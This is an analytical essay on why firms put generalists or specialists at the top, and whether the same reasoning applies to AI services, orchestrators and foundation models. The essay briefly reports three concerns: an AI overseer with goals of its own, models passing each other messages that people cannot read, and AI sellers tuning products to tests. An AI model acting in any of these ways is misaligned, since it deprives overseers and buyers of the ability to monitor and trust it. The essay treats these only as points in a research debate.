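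*Specialists and Generalists in Adaptive Organizations* (Takahashi, 2025) keeps the same contrast in a model of what mix of the two an organisation should have. In the model, specialists adapt better to changes in their own area because they know it deeply, and generalists coordinate better because they have done many tasks. Both advantages are assumptions, so the model can show how many generalists to employ if they coordinate better, but not that they do.

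### Directing more people

Sherwin Rosen, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1982 that exceptional people should be at the top because the person there affects how productive everyone below is. His argument doesn't depend on breadth, only on ability being worth more at the top than anywhere else, and worth most in the largest firms.

Suppose each worker in a firm would produce 110 units a day under one candidate to run it and 112 under another. Choosing the better candidate adds 20 units a day in a firm of ten workers and 2,000 in a firm of 1,000. The large firm can therefore outbid the small one for the better candidate, so the most able people end up running the largest firms, and small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay. Gains also compound through a chain of command. If three levels of managers each raise the output of the people below them by 10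 per cent, together they raise it by 33 per cent.

No one person runs everything because a manager has less time for each worker as the number of workers grows. Garicano's formula includes the same limit, and the scale argument also follows from it. Someone working alone meets one problem a day, but a manager who spends a tenth of a day on each question deals with ten. If one person can solve all of these problems and another only 80 per cent, the first solves a fifth of a problem more per day when they work alone and two more per day when they manage.

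Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, worked out how this affects incomes. The most skilled people make more use of their knowledge by leading large teams, so they have reason to learn more than they would if they worked alone. Less skilled workers can ask for help, so they learn less. Organising work this way reduces wage inequality among workers but increases income inequality among the most skilled.

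The scale argument fits the Swedish test scores, which were higher for chief executives of larger companies. It does not explain why varied careers pay more, because that premium did not grow with company size.

The larger an organization is, the more it gains from any quality that improves its leaders' decisions. If knowing several fields makes those decisions even slightly better, a large company has good reason to pay for it. But the same is true of deep knowledge of one field, which may be what a hospital or a research university needs. High executive pay therefore shows that executives' decisions matter, but not which qualities improve them.

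### What each theory requires of the top person

Of the five jobs in the table, only translation and promotion require breadth, and the breadth that translation requires is mostly vocabulary. The founder of a small company may do all five, but the other three don't need a generalist.

| Theory | What the top person does | What the job requires | Is breadth necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions (Garicano) | Solves problems that workers pass up | Depth: knowledge of rare problems | No, one field can be enough |
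| Translation (Crémer and colleagues) | Passes information between units that use different terms | Communication: the vocabulary of each unit | Yes, in vocabulary |
| Authority (Hart and Moore) | Carries out plans that use several assets together | Authority over all the assets involved | No, only a broad remit |
| Promotion (Ferreira and Sah) | Leads specialists from different areas | Breadth: some expertise in many areas | Yes, especially in complex or unpredictable organisations |
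| Scale (Rosen) | Makes decisions that affect many people's output | Talent for those decisions | No |

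## Can specialists be coordinated without one generalist at the top?

Specialists can often coordinate without one generalist at the top. Prices and shared standards help coordinate the millions of specialists in an economy, though nobody coordinates all of them. Within a firm, specialists can also talk to each other and keep their own decisions, or several people can together have the breadth that one founder lacks. Each arrangement has a weak point where a single coordinator tends to reappear.

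### Prices

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single authority could plan an economy well, because the knowledge it would need never exists in one place. Much of it is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a planner, because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for a decision.

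In his example, a tin mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises, so its users economise. Some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer too, and the makers of goods that contain those substitutes also adjust. Hardly any of these people know why tin became scarcer, and they don't need to know in order to adjust.

The engineers at the glucose-patch company could respond in the same way. Say each patch contains 10 cents' worth of silver, and another conductor works equally well but costs 12 cents. If the price of silver rises by half, the silver in each patch costs 15 cents, and the engineers switch without the company needing an expert on mining.

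This works because silver is the same to every buyer and has a quoted price. Hayek accepted that prices do the job less well as they become more rigid, though he thought other contract terms would then adjust instead. Prices are also a poor guide to quality when quality is hard to see. The founder can infer from a high fee for regulatory lawyers that such lawyers are scarce, but not whether a particular one is good. Hayek noticed this problem but put it aside. He granted that a body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but added that this was "merely shifting the difficulty to the problem of selecting the experts". Lazear's argument for balanced skills starts from the same difficulty.

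Prices also coordinate firms better than they coordinate the people inside them. The buyers of tin are mostly companies, and Hayek described their managers as constantly struggling to keep costs down. When the patch company's chemists propose a thicker coating, there is no market price for a fourteen-day patch that nobody has made yet, or for a delay in its approval.

### Standards and routines

Hayek also pointed out that people rely on "formulas, symbols, and rules whose meaning we do not understand", and so benefit from knowledge they do not have. Standards can help specialists in the same way. Suppose the chemists and engineers agree at the outset that the coating will be at most 0.2 millimetres thick and that the casing will leave room for it. The chemists can then change their recipe without asking the engineers, and the engineers can redesign the casing without learning any chemistry.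 Routines do the same for a sequence of steps. If every change to the patch goes to the lawyers before the factory, nobody has to decide each time whom to tell.

Someone must understand both sides well enough to write the rule they share, but it only has to be written once, and two specialists can write it together. The four companies that designed the B-2 bomber relied on such rules, and AI agents do too when they exchange requests through protocols.

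Standards don't always reduce the number of managers. Guadalupe, Wulf and Li, in *The Rise of the Functional Manager*, give the example of a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, which has the same format whatever the product, so computers can easily combine financial information from across a company. Among the 300 large American companies in their data, those that invested more in information technology had more heads of departments such as finance, law and personnel reporting directly to the chief executive. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that standardised information is easier to manage from the centre.

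A standard also covers only what the people who wrote it foresaw. If the new coating is 0.4 millimetres thick, the chemists can tell from the rule that it won't fit, but not whether the company should change the rule.

### Specialists who keep their own decisions and talk

In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek found that closer coordination requires somebody in charge only under certain conditions. Many people assume that it requires this in general. Kellogg Insight's 2008 article about the research, which has the same title, gives the example of the American debate after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when politicians called for one director of national intelligence so that the agencies would work together better.

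Their model has two divisions of one company, for example a European and an American office that each choose a design for the same product. The European office's profit is

profit = K − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

K is the most the office could earn, d₁ is its own design, d₂ is the American design, and θ₁ is the design that European customers would like best. The number δ (delta) measures how much it costs for the two designs to differ, perhaps because the factory then needs two production lines. Only the European manager knows θ₁, and only the American manager knows the equivalent for America. They can send messages, but nobody can check whether the messages are true.

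The company can let the managers talk to each other and then each choose their own design, or it can have them both report to a head office that chooses both designs to maximize total profit.

Managers exaggerate whether head office chooses the designs or they choose for themselves. If European customers want a much thinner patch, the European manager expects head office to compromise, so he reports that they want an extremely thin one. Head office knows he exaggerates and can treat his report only as a rough guide. The more costly it is for the designs to differ, the more head office compromises and the more he exaggerates. When the managers choose for themselves, they exaggerate less as a mismatch becomes more costly, because each takes more account of the other's plans and there is less to gain from overstating the case.

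The table below compares the two arrangements using the formulas that Alonso and colleagues derive. Losses are scaled so that 100 is what the company would lose if both offices used one fixed design and ignored local tastes. The cost of mismatch is low at δ = 0.1 and high at δ = 1.

| Cost of mismatch | Weight managers put on their own division's profit | Loss if head office decides | Loss if managers decide |
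|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| Low | 100% | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| High | 60% | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| High | 100% | 46.0 | 50.0 |

Head office does better only when a mismatch is costly and the managers care mainly about their own divisions. Alonso and colleagues show that if each manager puts less than 17/28 of the weight (about 61 per cent) on their own division, it is better to let the managers decide, however costly a mismatch is. The difference between the two arrangements is usually small, so a company that chose the wrong one might never notice.

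General Motors tried to meet these conditions. Before 1918, each division head had a contract for a share of that division's profits, so he could gain by acting against the rest of the company. In 1923 Alfred Sloan, the company's longtime head, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas while each division kept control of its own work. The company also introduced bonuses based on the profits of the whole corporation as well as those of each person's division, which Sloan thought mattered almost as much as the committees. In the early 1990s, BP split its oil and gas exploration business into almost 50 units, whose heads at first concentrated on their own results. BP then created groups where they could share information, and considered help given to other units when deciding promotions.

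These cases fit the model, but Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that had tested it. Their result is weaker when one manager decides first. That manager can suit their own division, knowing that the other will have to adjust, so head office does better when coordination matters enough. Product development often works this way. If the chemists settle on a coating before the engineers design the casing, the engineers have to work around it. The model also assumes that the managers understand each other perfectly, but chemists and lawyers often do not.

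### Founding teams that are balanced between them

A founder with uneven skills can look for a partner with the opposite strengths. Suppose Nora, who scores 10 in chemistry and 4 in selling, teams up with someone who scores 4 in chemistry and 10 in selling. Together they have 10 in both, so under Lazear's rule, with λ at 1.5, their firm would earn 15. They could earn 20 between them as employees, so the firm would have to earn a third more than the rule predicts to match that. Sam, whose skills are balanced, does not have to split his profits with a partner.

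A partnership therefore makes most sense for firms that can grow. D'Acunto, Tate and Yang (2020), in *Entrepreneurial Teams*, studied growth using government employment records for all American firms that started in 2010. They treated everyone on a firm's first payroll as the founding team and looked up which industries each person had worked in since 2002. They based their measure of variety on the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares of the team's experience in each industry. Four people who had each spent their whole career in a different industry would score 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, while four people from the same industry would score 1.

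Four people who had each divided their time equally among the same four industries would also score 0.25, although all of them are generalists. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore measured separately how much the members differed from one another and how varied each member's own career was. The differences between members were more strongly linked to growth. Teams whose members differed by one standard deviation more had employment growth over five years 3.8 percentage points higher (about 16 per cent above the average rate) and sales growth 4.1 points higher (about 10 per cent above the average). Firms whose individual members had more varied careers were significantly more likely to fail.

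The link between team variety and growth was stronger in innovative industries and those with unpredictable sales. The published version of *Entrepreneurial Teams* adds that it came mainly from innovative industries and from teams whose members could coordinate easily. Varied teams might also grow faster because promising firms attract a wide range of people. To check this, D’Acunto and colleagues looked at firms that lost a team member in their first year. The risk of failure rose more when nobody remaining at the firm had experience of the same industries, which suggests that the missing knowledge mattered.

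Industries are a rough proxy for skills, as past roles were in the studies of individual founders. The first payroll also includes people who had no part in running the firm, so the results show that having different kinds of knowledge in the firm helps, but much less about how the team used it.

People with different backgrounds seem to work together best when they also have something in common. The online entrepreneurship publication EIX describes a study of about 6,000 founding teams in technology manufacturing. Firms were more likely to survive when their founding teams had varied experience and included members who had worked together before. The Wisconsin School of Business, apparently describing the same research, reports that founders with varied experience alone failed more often. It suggests that founders from the same company bring common knowledge and routines, which help in the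 way a standard does.

Grillitsch and his co-researchers found that Swedish start-ups between 1997 and 2012 grew faster if they brought in new skills early, and more slowly if they added them later. Late additions may disrupt a team that already works well, but struggling firms may also be more likely to look for new people.

Some firms don't need a varied team because another firm supplies the missing skills. Stanford researcher Eesley usually advised founders to build a balanced team, but told Stanford Engineering's *Innovative founders give tech start-ups edge, Stanford research shows* that he had begun to worry the advice was harming some of them. *How Strategy and Industry Should Shape Your Choice of Co-Founders* compares varied and purely technical teams in more than 2,000 ventures started by graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and concludes that neither is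 always better. According to EIX, varied teams suited firms that competed in the market, while technical teams suited firms that worked with others to bring their inventions to market. This is probably because the partner already has salespeople and lawyers. The patch company's chemists and engineers could license their design to a large manufacturer without hiring either.

### Larger executive teams

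Established companies have also added specialists at the top. In *Who Lives in the C-Suite?*, Guadalupe, Li and Wulf (2012) counted the people who reported directly to the chief executive in large American companies. They distinguished functional managers, who oversee one specialism such as finance or marketing across the company, from general managers, who run a business unit and all its functions.

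| Average number reporting to the chief executive | Late 1980s | Mid-2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Functional managers | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| General managers | 1.6 | 2.9 |

The team roughly doubled in size, and functional managers made up about three quarters of the increase. But their share of the team rose only from about two thirds to 70 per cent, so the balance between specialists and generalists changed much less than the team's size. The later figures also come from only 43 companies.

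At IBM, adding specialists to the top team took decisions away from the heads of business units. When Louis Gerstner took over in 1993, the units ran their own marketing, with about 100 campaigns and various advertising agencies. Gerstner appointed a chief marketing officer, who moved the company's advertising to a single agency. By 1994 Gerstner had nine functional managers and five general managers reporting to him. Unit heads at other companies seem to have lost authority too. Guadalupe and colleagues found that division managers' pay fell by 5.4 per cent for each additional manager of a function close to the product, such as marketing or research, who joined the top team. They do not claim that one caused the other.

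More specialists at the top can mean more work for the person above them. Five people can disagree in ten pairs, and ten people in 45. Alan Mulally, who led Ford's recovery after 2006, held a weekly meeting with his 18 direct reports and covered the walls of two rooms with 280 performance charts. Cristóbal Conde, who ran the software company SunGard, found that his micromanagement was driving away the best functional managers, and decided to hire excellent people and leave them alone. Guadalupe and colleagues expect chief executives with more functional managers under them to work more like Mulally, but their data do not show how the executives spent their time.

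### Who settles disputes between fields?

None of this research compares teams that had a final decision-maker with similar teams that had none. The indirect evidence mostly suggests that firms keep one. The larger executive teams still reported to a single chief executive. Sloan set up the committee at General Motors from the top of the company, and it mainly passed on information. D'Acunto and colleagues found that firms with varied founding teams moved sooner to generalist professional managers from outside the industry. The varied teams grew faster, which may be why they needed such managers earlier, but they still needed a generalist despite their collective breadth.

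PepsiCo comes closest to a counterexample. In the 1980s and early 1990s it owned Pizza Hut, Taco Bell and KFC, and let the heads of the three chains decide whether to do anything together. But Pizza Hut can sell pizza without coordinating with KFC, whereas a patch is useless if its coating doesn't fit its casing.

The person who settles disputes may need authority more than breadth. In the model by Alonso and colleagues, head office knows only what the managers report about their markets, and its advantage is that it favours neither division. When a mismatch between the divisions is costly and the managers care only about their own divisions, a head office that knew both markets perfectly would reduce the loss from 46 to 40. When the managers put 60 per cent of the weight on their own division, it would reduce the loss from 42.1 to 40. Breadth at the top is therefore worth most when specialists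 argue for their own side, because someone who knows the subject can tell when they are exaggerating.

A firm can therefore get the breadth it needs from the way it organizes several people rather than from one person, but this works badly for some decisions. New kinds of decisions are difficult because they have no market price and the existing standards were written for something else. Closely linked decisions are difficult when specialists put their own fields first, or when one group's choice forces the others to adjust. Varied founding teams did best in innovative industries, but they were compared with narrower teams, not with teams led by a generalist.

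The thicker coating is a hard case on both counts. The company's chemists, engineers, lawyers and salespeople together know everything the decision requires, but each group has a reason to overstate its own difficulties. They might still reach an agreement, especially if they all own shares in the company. If they can't, someone has to choose, and a person who can follow all four arguments will choose better.

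## What do the AI-services model and its critics say about the coordinating role?

The patch company needs someone to decide on the thicker coating because each specialist understands only part of the question. An economy of AI services would face similar decisions. In his 2019 report, Drexler assumed that no service, including the one that coordinated the others and dealt with the user, would need every competence. His critics doubted that the coordinating service could stay narrow.

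### Broad competence from narrow parts

Drexler started from the observation that a corporation can do things that none of its employees can, because they know different things. One person can learn organic chemistry while another learns financial management, because the two subjects have little to do with each other. Drexler expected AI developers to benefit from the same independence by training systems for different fields separately.

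He then argued that the work can be divided, just as the learning can. Running a chemical plant takes chemists, engineers, accountants and someone to manage across them, and in his view the manager's task has "only limited overlap" with the knowledge the others use. A single system that did all of this would still need a part for each field and a part to coordinate them, though the divisions would be harder to see.

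His evidence from machine learning was a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. It contained thousands of small networks, all built alike, and a managing component that passed each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The developers didn't assign specialties, but during training the networks came to handle different features of grammar and meaning. The example supports division of labour, but not necessarily separate services, because the networks specialised inside one system. It fits equally well with the critics' view that developers should build a single system and let specialised parts develop during training.

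The claim about managers is based on the plant example and general reasoning, not on measurements. A manager's job can also be broad even if it overlaps only a little with each field. Someone who needed a twentieth of the specialists' knowledge in each of forty fields would have to learn as much as two specialists. Lazear's founder also has only a limited overlap with the lawyer, knowing just enough law to hire one.

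### Matching a request to a service

A coordinator that only has to send each task to the right service might need very little knowledge. Drexler proposed matching tasks to services with embeddings, a technique already common in machine learning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to something such as a picture, a sentence or a product. The numbers work like a position on a map, and training places similar things close together. Tasks and services would share one map, with each service near the tasks it does well.

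Suppose the patch factory has a photo of a patch and wants to find any bubbles in the coating. The system first gives the request a position. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of dimensions, usually without names, but three named ones are enough here:

- whether the input is a picture (positive) or text (negative)
- whether the subject is manufactured goods (positive) or living things (negative)
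- whether the answer points to particular places (positive) or gives one overall verdict (negative)

On a scale from −2 to 2, the request might be at (2, 2, 1).

The system then compares this position with the stored positions of the services. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The system multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths. Every list in this example has a length of 3, so the system divides by 9. For the car-paint service below, the result is (2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) ÷ 9, or 0.89.

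| Service | Position | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Finds scratches in photos of car paint | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 |
| Finds moles in photos of skin | (2, −1, 2) | 0.44 |
| Finds clauses in supply contracts | (−2, 1, 2) | 0 |

Next, the system checks the closest few services against conditions that distance captures badly, such as whether a service can run on the factory's own computer. If the car-paint service passes, the system sends it the photo and gets back a picture with the faults marked. Because bubbles differ from scratches, the service might first need extra training on photos of patches. Drexler saw finding near matches as an advantage of the map, because they are good starting points for new services.

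Some requests will not closely match any existing service. Drexler pictured services as tiles on a floor, with broader services as larger tiles. A request that falls into a gap goes to a slower, more expensive service that trains new services. As a further backup, he imagined AI research systems that could search for new designs and training methods to fill the gap.

The search would take little computing. Drexler cited an algorithm that Alibaba used to recommend products. It could find the hundred nearest neighbours among more than ten million positions in milliseconds. This example shows that the lookup works at scale, but not that closeness on the map predicts how well a service will do a job. Drexler thought that closeness would predict this on a well-trained map. The coordinator could then choose a good specialist from records of past results, without understanding the specialist's field.

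The decision about the thicker coating would be hard to place on such a map because nobody has made it before, so there are no past results. It also covers several tasks, and somebody has to split it into questions about sensor speed, the clinical trial and the hospitals' expectations before any of them can be placed on the map. Drexler expected high-level services to do this by delegating to narrower ones, and much of the criticism concerns whether they could.

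### Can every task be split?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services would be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. But he argued that many complex tasks do not split into separate parts, and gave his own essay on Drexler as an example. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

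Ngo objected to people choosing what each part of an AI system does, though not to the system having parts. He thought nobody understands the best ways of organising thought well enough to design them, so he expected systems that learn their own internal divisions to outperform systems made of services that each have a known task.

Ngo also argued that even if each service worked well, combining them for new tasks would "require a broad understanding of the world". This is the most direct claim in the debate that the coordinator must be a generalist. Separately, he worried that such an overseer might have goals of its own. He guessed that Drexler would answer that the overseer could itself consist of narrower services.

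That answer doesn't solve the problem, because something still has to coordinate the services inside the overseer. A fixed sequence could do this for familiar requests, with one service listing the fields involved, another writing a question for each, and a third combining the replies, but it may leave out the most important step when a request is unfamiliar.

A similar exchange took place under Rohin Shah's summary of the report on the forum LessWrong. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little past data to train it on, and a narrow system could easily miss consequences that nobody has seen before. A general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but it could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah, an AI safety researcher, admitted that he had no detailed answer. He relied on the trend of AI handling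 increasingly complex tasks, and on the hope that people can break hard problems into smaller questions until each is easy enough to answer.

Neither side had tested whether hard problems can be broken down like this. Ngo's example is small, since one person can write an essay in a few days, while companies routinely split much larger projects. But splitting a project usually leaves some work undivided. At the patch company, the chemists can work out how long the thicker coating lasts and the lawyers can work out what the regulator will require, but weighing those answers against each other is a single task that falls to the founder. Ngo's example is therefore a better argument for a broadly competent coordinator than for replacing the specialists.

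### Would one trained system do better?

Shah expected a single system to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once somebody could build such a system. His evidence was the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on the final result instead of building and joining separate parts. End-to-end training had overtaken the older approach in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be overtaking it in robotics. He later added that, for any particular task, a structured collection of services comes first because it needs less computing power, and an integrated system gradually replaces it when there is enough computing power, data and model capacity.

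Drexler replied to Shah that people expect a general agent to be more integrated, flexible or efficient because of "an illusion of simplicity", which arises when a closed box hides the mechanism. In his report, Drexler argued that end-to-end training and services are compatible, because a broad ability covers many tasks, each with its own inputs and results. Shah's examples fit this reply fairly well, since they suggest that a translation service doesn't need a separate grammar module, but not that the same network should also design circuits.

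Foundation models have since weakened Drexler's reply, because one model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. This fits Ngo's earlier argument that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services need similar faculties, it may be more efficient to build them once.

Suppose that training a separate system for each task costs 100, while training a foundation model costs 1,000 and adapting it to each task costs 1. The foundation model is then cheaper for more than ten tasks. For a thousand tasks, the separate systems cost 100,000 and the foundation model costs 2,000, including adaptation. An economy that automates thousands of tasks therefore has a strong reason to start from a few general models.

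Large general models cost more to run, so companies can save money by compressing them into specialized models for routine jobs. Suppose a very general model costs $10 per answer and a small translation model costs one cent. Translating 100 million sentences would cost $1 billion with the general model and $1 million with the small one. But using the general model as a chief executive that made a thousand decisions a year would cost only $10,000, which is trivial for a large company. A very general model is therefore most affordable at the top, where there are few decisions and each affects a lot of other work. It is still unclear from companies' results under generalist chief executives whether breadth improves those decisions.

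Services can also share some of their training without merging. In the discussion under Shah's summary, another commenter described a language service that supplies a translation service, a keyboard's autocorrect and several text classifiers. Each could send information about its errors back to the language service, which would improve for all of them. Shah broadly agreed that there is a range between fully separate and fully integrated systems. He thought the main drawback of joint training would be that what the services pass to each other would be harder to interpret.

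### What the size of firms suggests

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson treated the dispute between Drexler and his critics as one about efficiency. He used "lump" to mean a large set of tasks that would be much less efficient if split among several services. He thought the critics were predicting very large lumps, and compared the critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end with a few huge firms running everything.

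Economists explain the size of firms partly by what they make and what they buy. A firm does better to make things that it must coordinate closely with its main decisions, or that are hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, Hanson argued, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not become huge. The patch company makes its own coating because any change to it affects the sensor and the casing, but it can buy cardboard boxes from anyone. By this reasoning, AI services would merge where their tasks are as closely linked as the coating and the sensor, and otherwise stay separate.

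Hanson also thought the critics had inferred too much from the success of end-to-end training. The best machine-learning systems still had a lot of internal structure, and he expected systems with a much wider scope to need more of it. People have repeatedly underestimated how hard it is to build large software without clear divisions. He noted that throughout history some systems have become more integrated and others less so, and that little can be inferred from this about a general trend.

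One critic he answered, Peter McCluskey, was concerned about speed. Drexler wanted people, with help from AI, to break a goal such as curing cancer into narrower goals that they could check. McCluskey thought a single agent might reach a cure sooner, perhaps by hours and perhaps by months. A firm would consider the delays caused by dividing work when deciding whether to make something or buy it, so Hanson's approach can accommodate McCluskey's objection, but someone would still have to estimate the delay.

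The comparison with firms is less reassuring than Hanson suggests. Managers' limited time partly limits a firm's size, but it may not limit AI systems in the same way, because a company can run many copies of the same system. High fixed costs also favour large firms, and Hanson wanted governments to reduce the fixed costs of complying with regulation. Training a foundation model is another large fixed cost, so a few companies may supply the general models while many others adapt them.

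Hanson's argument is also about how many tasks one supplier will perform, not how much a coordinator needs to know. Even if thousands of small suppliers offer AI services, each customer has to choose some of them and combine their results. The people running small firms may need broader knowledge than those running large ones, since small firms can't afford a specialist in every field. So Hanson could be right that there will be no giant system, and Ngo could also be right that whatever combines the services needs a broad understanding of the world.

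### Generality as a specialised role

Drexler's more recent position is closer to his critics'. His report predated GPT-2, an early large language model, and in *Orchestrating Intelligence* he admits that he had no idea how strong and general such models could become. In 2019 he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. In 2025 he described large models as the natural orchestrators, which would specialise in comprehension, high-level reasoning and keeping track of context, and would use their broader understanding to define tasks for smaller models.

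This largely concedes Ngo's point that whatever combines services needs a broad understanding. But Drexler had already argued in his 2019 report that a translation service could benefit from extensive world knowledge and still do nothing except translate. He now assigns generality to one kind of component, whereas in the report it came mainly from the whole collection of services.

But in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he writes that the orchestrator needs "wisdom about what to ask or request" rather than encyclopedic knowledge. He suggests that developers could leave selected subjects out of its training data and let it consult outside services on them. He also says that a model specialised in orchestration could direct enormous resources while having minimal capabilities of its own. That last claim fits awkwardly with his description of large models that are good at comprehension and reasoning,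 unless he means that the orchestrator lacks only the specialists' skills.

A coordinator needs some knowledge of each field to know what to ask. If the patch company's founder has never heard that a design change can mean repeating part of a clinical trial, she won't ask the lawyers about the thicker coating, though they could explain the details if she did. An orchestrator would likewise need an outline of every specialism, including the kinds of change that matter to it. This is far less than the specialists know, but leaving a subject out of the orchestrator's training may also make it unable to recognize when to consult a specialist. It could ask every service about every change, but it would then have to make more queries and weigh more answers.

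Drexler's main reason to keep specialists is the cost of training. The computing needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters takes a hundred times as much computing to train. By this calculation, the computing used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. Drexler estimates that the smaller models would together hold 10 to 100 times as much information and do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar.

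These estimates assume that the smaller models learn different things. If each of the 100 models uses 40 billion parameters for the grammar, common sense and reasoning they all need, only 10 billion are left for its specialism. Counting the shared part once, the models then hold 1,040 billion parameters' worth of distinct knowledge, about twice as much as the large model rather than ten times. This is Ngo's point about shared faculties. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialised branches. Repeating the core wastes little if it is as compact as he thinks, but general models keep much of their advantage if most of what makes a specialist useful is in the core.

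Drexler recognises that developers had mostly built larger general models instead of collections of specialists. He attributes this to constraints other than computing. A good cardiology model, for example, needs cardiologists to choose the data and judge the results, and AI companies found capital easier to obtain than that kind of expertise. He expects AI assistants to help experts build their own models, and AI orchestrators to make those models easier to combine.

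His evidence that companies were already making this change is weak. He writes that orchestration had halved computing costs in some cases, but an AI model wrote the footnote containing the figures. He hadn't checked them, and he asks readers not to cite them as facts. Shah's and Drexler's forecasts could also both be right. An integrated system might do every task better while a collection of specialists did most of them well enough for much less money.

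Researchers also still disagree about whether people could follow what the coordinator is doing. Ngo thought systems that learned their own roles and connections would outcompete services whose roles and connections people could understand. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler argues that separate components with defined interfaces would be easier to inspect than one large model. But he also expects models to stop exchanging text and pass each other lists of numbers instead, which few people could read without further tools. A person might then see that the orchestrator had sent the regulatory service a query about the thicker coating, but not be able to read the query.

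## Do the reasons for a generalist at the top apply to AI services?

Most of the reasons apply less strongly to AI services than to people. Few people know several fields, and each person can attend only one meeting at a time, so a firm has to choose carefully where to put its generalist. Foundation models are usually broad, and a company can run as many copies of one as it can pay for. But a broad model tends to cost more to run than a narrow one, which gives companies a new reason to use it only at the top.

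### Scarce talent

A founder who studies law has less time for chemistry, but a foundation model learns about both in the same training run, and any firm can then rent it. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) argues that language models lower the cost of general-purpose thinking much as steam power lowered the cost of mechanical work.

Their main example is a few years old. BloombergGPT, a model trained mostly on financial documents, beat the general model GPT-3 on financial tasks. GPT-4, a later general model, then beat BloombergGPT on such tasks and was also good at many other things. GPT-4 had more varied data and more computing power, so a broad model can overtake a specialist if its developers spend enough. But the comparison covers only one field.

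Rosen's argument that the best people should run the largest firms also changes with AI. A chief executive can work full time for only one firm, so the larger firm outbids the smaller one, but a firm of ten and a firm of 1,000 can both run the best model. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) shows that if several models need about the same amount of computing, firms will use only the most capable one. They will use a weaker model only if it needs much less computing. People with less knowledge still find work because each has their own time to offer.

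*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) points out, however, that copies of one model have the same strengths and weaknesses, while people differ in what they do well. A team of people can therefore do better than a more competent AI system. If a model has never learned that a new coating can mean repeating a clinical trial, a second copy checking its work will probably miss it too.

### Judging the specialists

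Lazear's founder needs to know some law because she may not find out for years whether she hired a good lawyer. A buyer of AI services can often test their quality in an afternoon. Suppose one service reads patent claims correctly 90 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent. If the buyer runs both on a hundred old claims with known answers, the better service will almost certainly score higher, and the buyer doesn't need to know patent law to compare the scores. The result also applies to every copy of the service, whereas testing one lawyer reveals little about the next.

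Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect people to use AI agents to find and evaluate other agents through interviews, simulations and comparisons of test scores. They also expect that buyers will worry about sellers tuning their products to the tests, and that it will be hard to assign blame when an agent fails.

Testing a service also requires old cases with known answers. The patch company could find plenty of these for reading patent claims, but none for the question about the thicker coating. Whoever receives the regulatory service's advice on that question has to judge the advice itself, and some knowledge of regulation helps an AI coordinator do this, as it helps a founder. A buyer who knows no law may also choose test cases that are too easy.

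### Problems that the workers can't solve

In the earlier example of the fifty assembly workers, only the manager learned about the rare fault, which saved on training. An AI developer could train one model and copy it fifty times, so the developer would have no reason to limit that knowledge to the manager unless the knowledge made every copy more expensive to run.

The manager's limited time also matters less. If workers each meet one problem a day and solve 80 per cent of them, and each question takes a hundredth of the manager's day instead of a tenth, one manager can serve 500 workers instead of 50. A company that needs more capacity can run another copy of the model, so the span of control is limited by cost.

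Ide and Talamàs added AI to a version of Garicano's hierarchy in which firms have at most two layers. Workers attempt problems, and solvers help with the ones the workers can't solve. Every AI agent has the same knowledge, so an AI solver could only solve problems that the AI workers had already solved. No firm in the model therefore puts AI in both layers.

AI's role depends on how much it knows compared with people. If it knows about as much as the people who were workers before it arrived, firms use it as a worker, and some of those people become solvers. If it knows as much as the people who were solvers, firms use it as a solver, and some of those people move to ordinary production. In either case, some firms may also use it in the other role, but no firm uses it in both. No human solver knows less than the AI.

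The people at the top can gain a lot from this. Suppose that each question takes half of a solver's time, AI workers solve 85 per cent of problems, and a particular person can solve 95 per cent. She can serve about 13 AI workers. Together they produce 12.7 units of output and the computing costs 11.3, so she keeps about 1.3, compared with the 0.95 she would produce alone.

These results assume that some problems remain too hard for the AI and that there is more work than people and computers can do. If there were more computing power than work, people who knew less than the AI would become unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people would specialise in the problems the AI couldn't solve.

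Ide and Talamàs also compare autonomous AI, which can both carry out work and give advice, with non-autonomous AI, which can only advise. Firms can use non-autonomous AI as a solver but not as a worker, so in this model the lower position requires more autonomy than the upper one. Neither kind of AI chooses its own goals, since the model does not explain where the work comes from.

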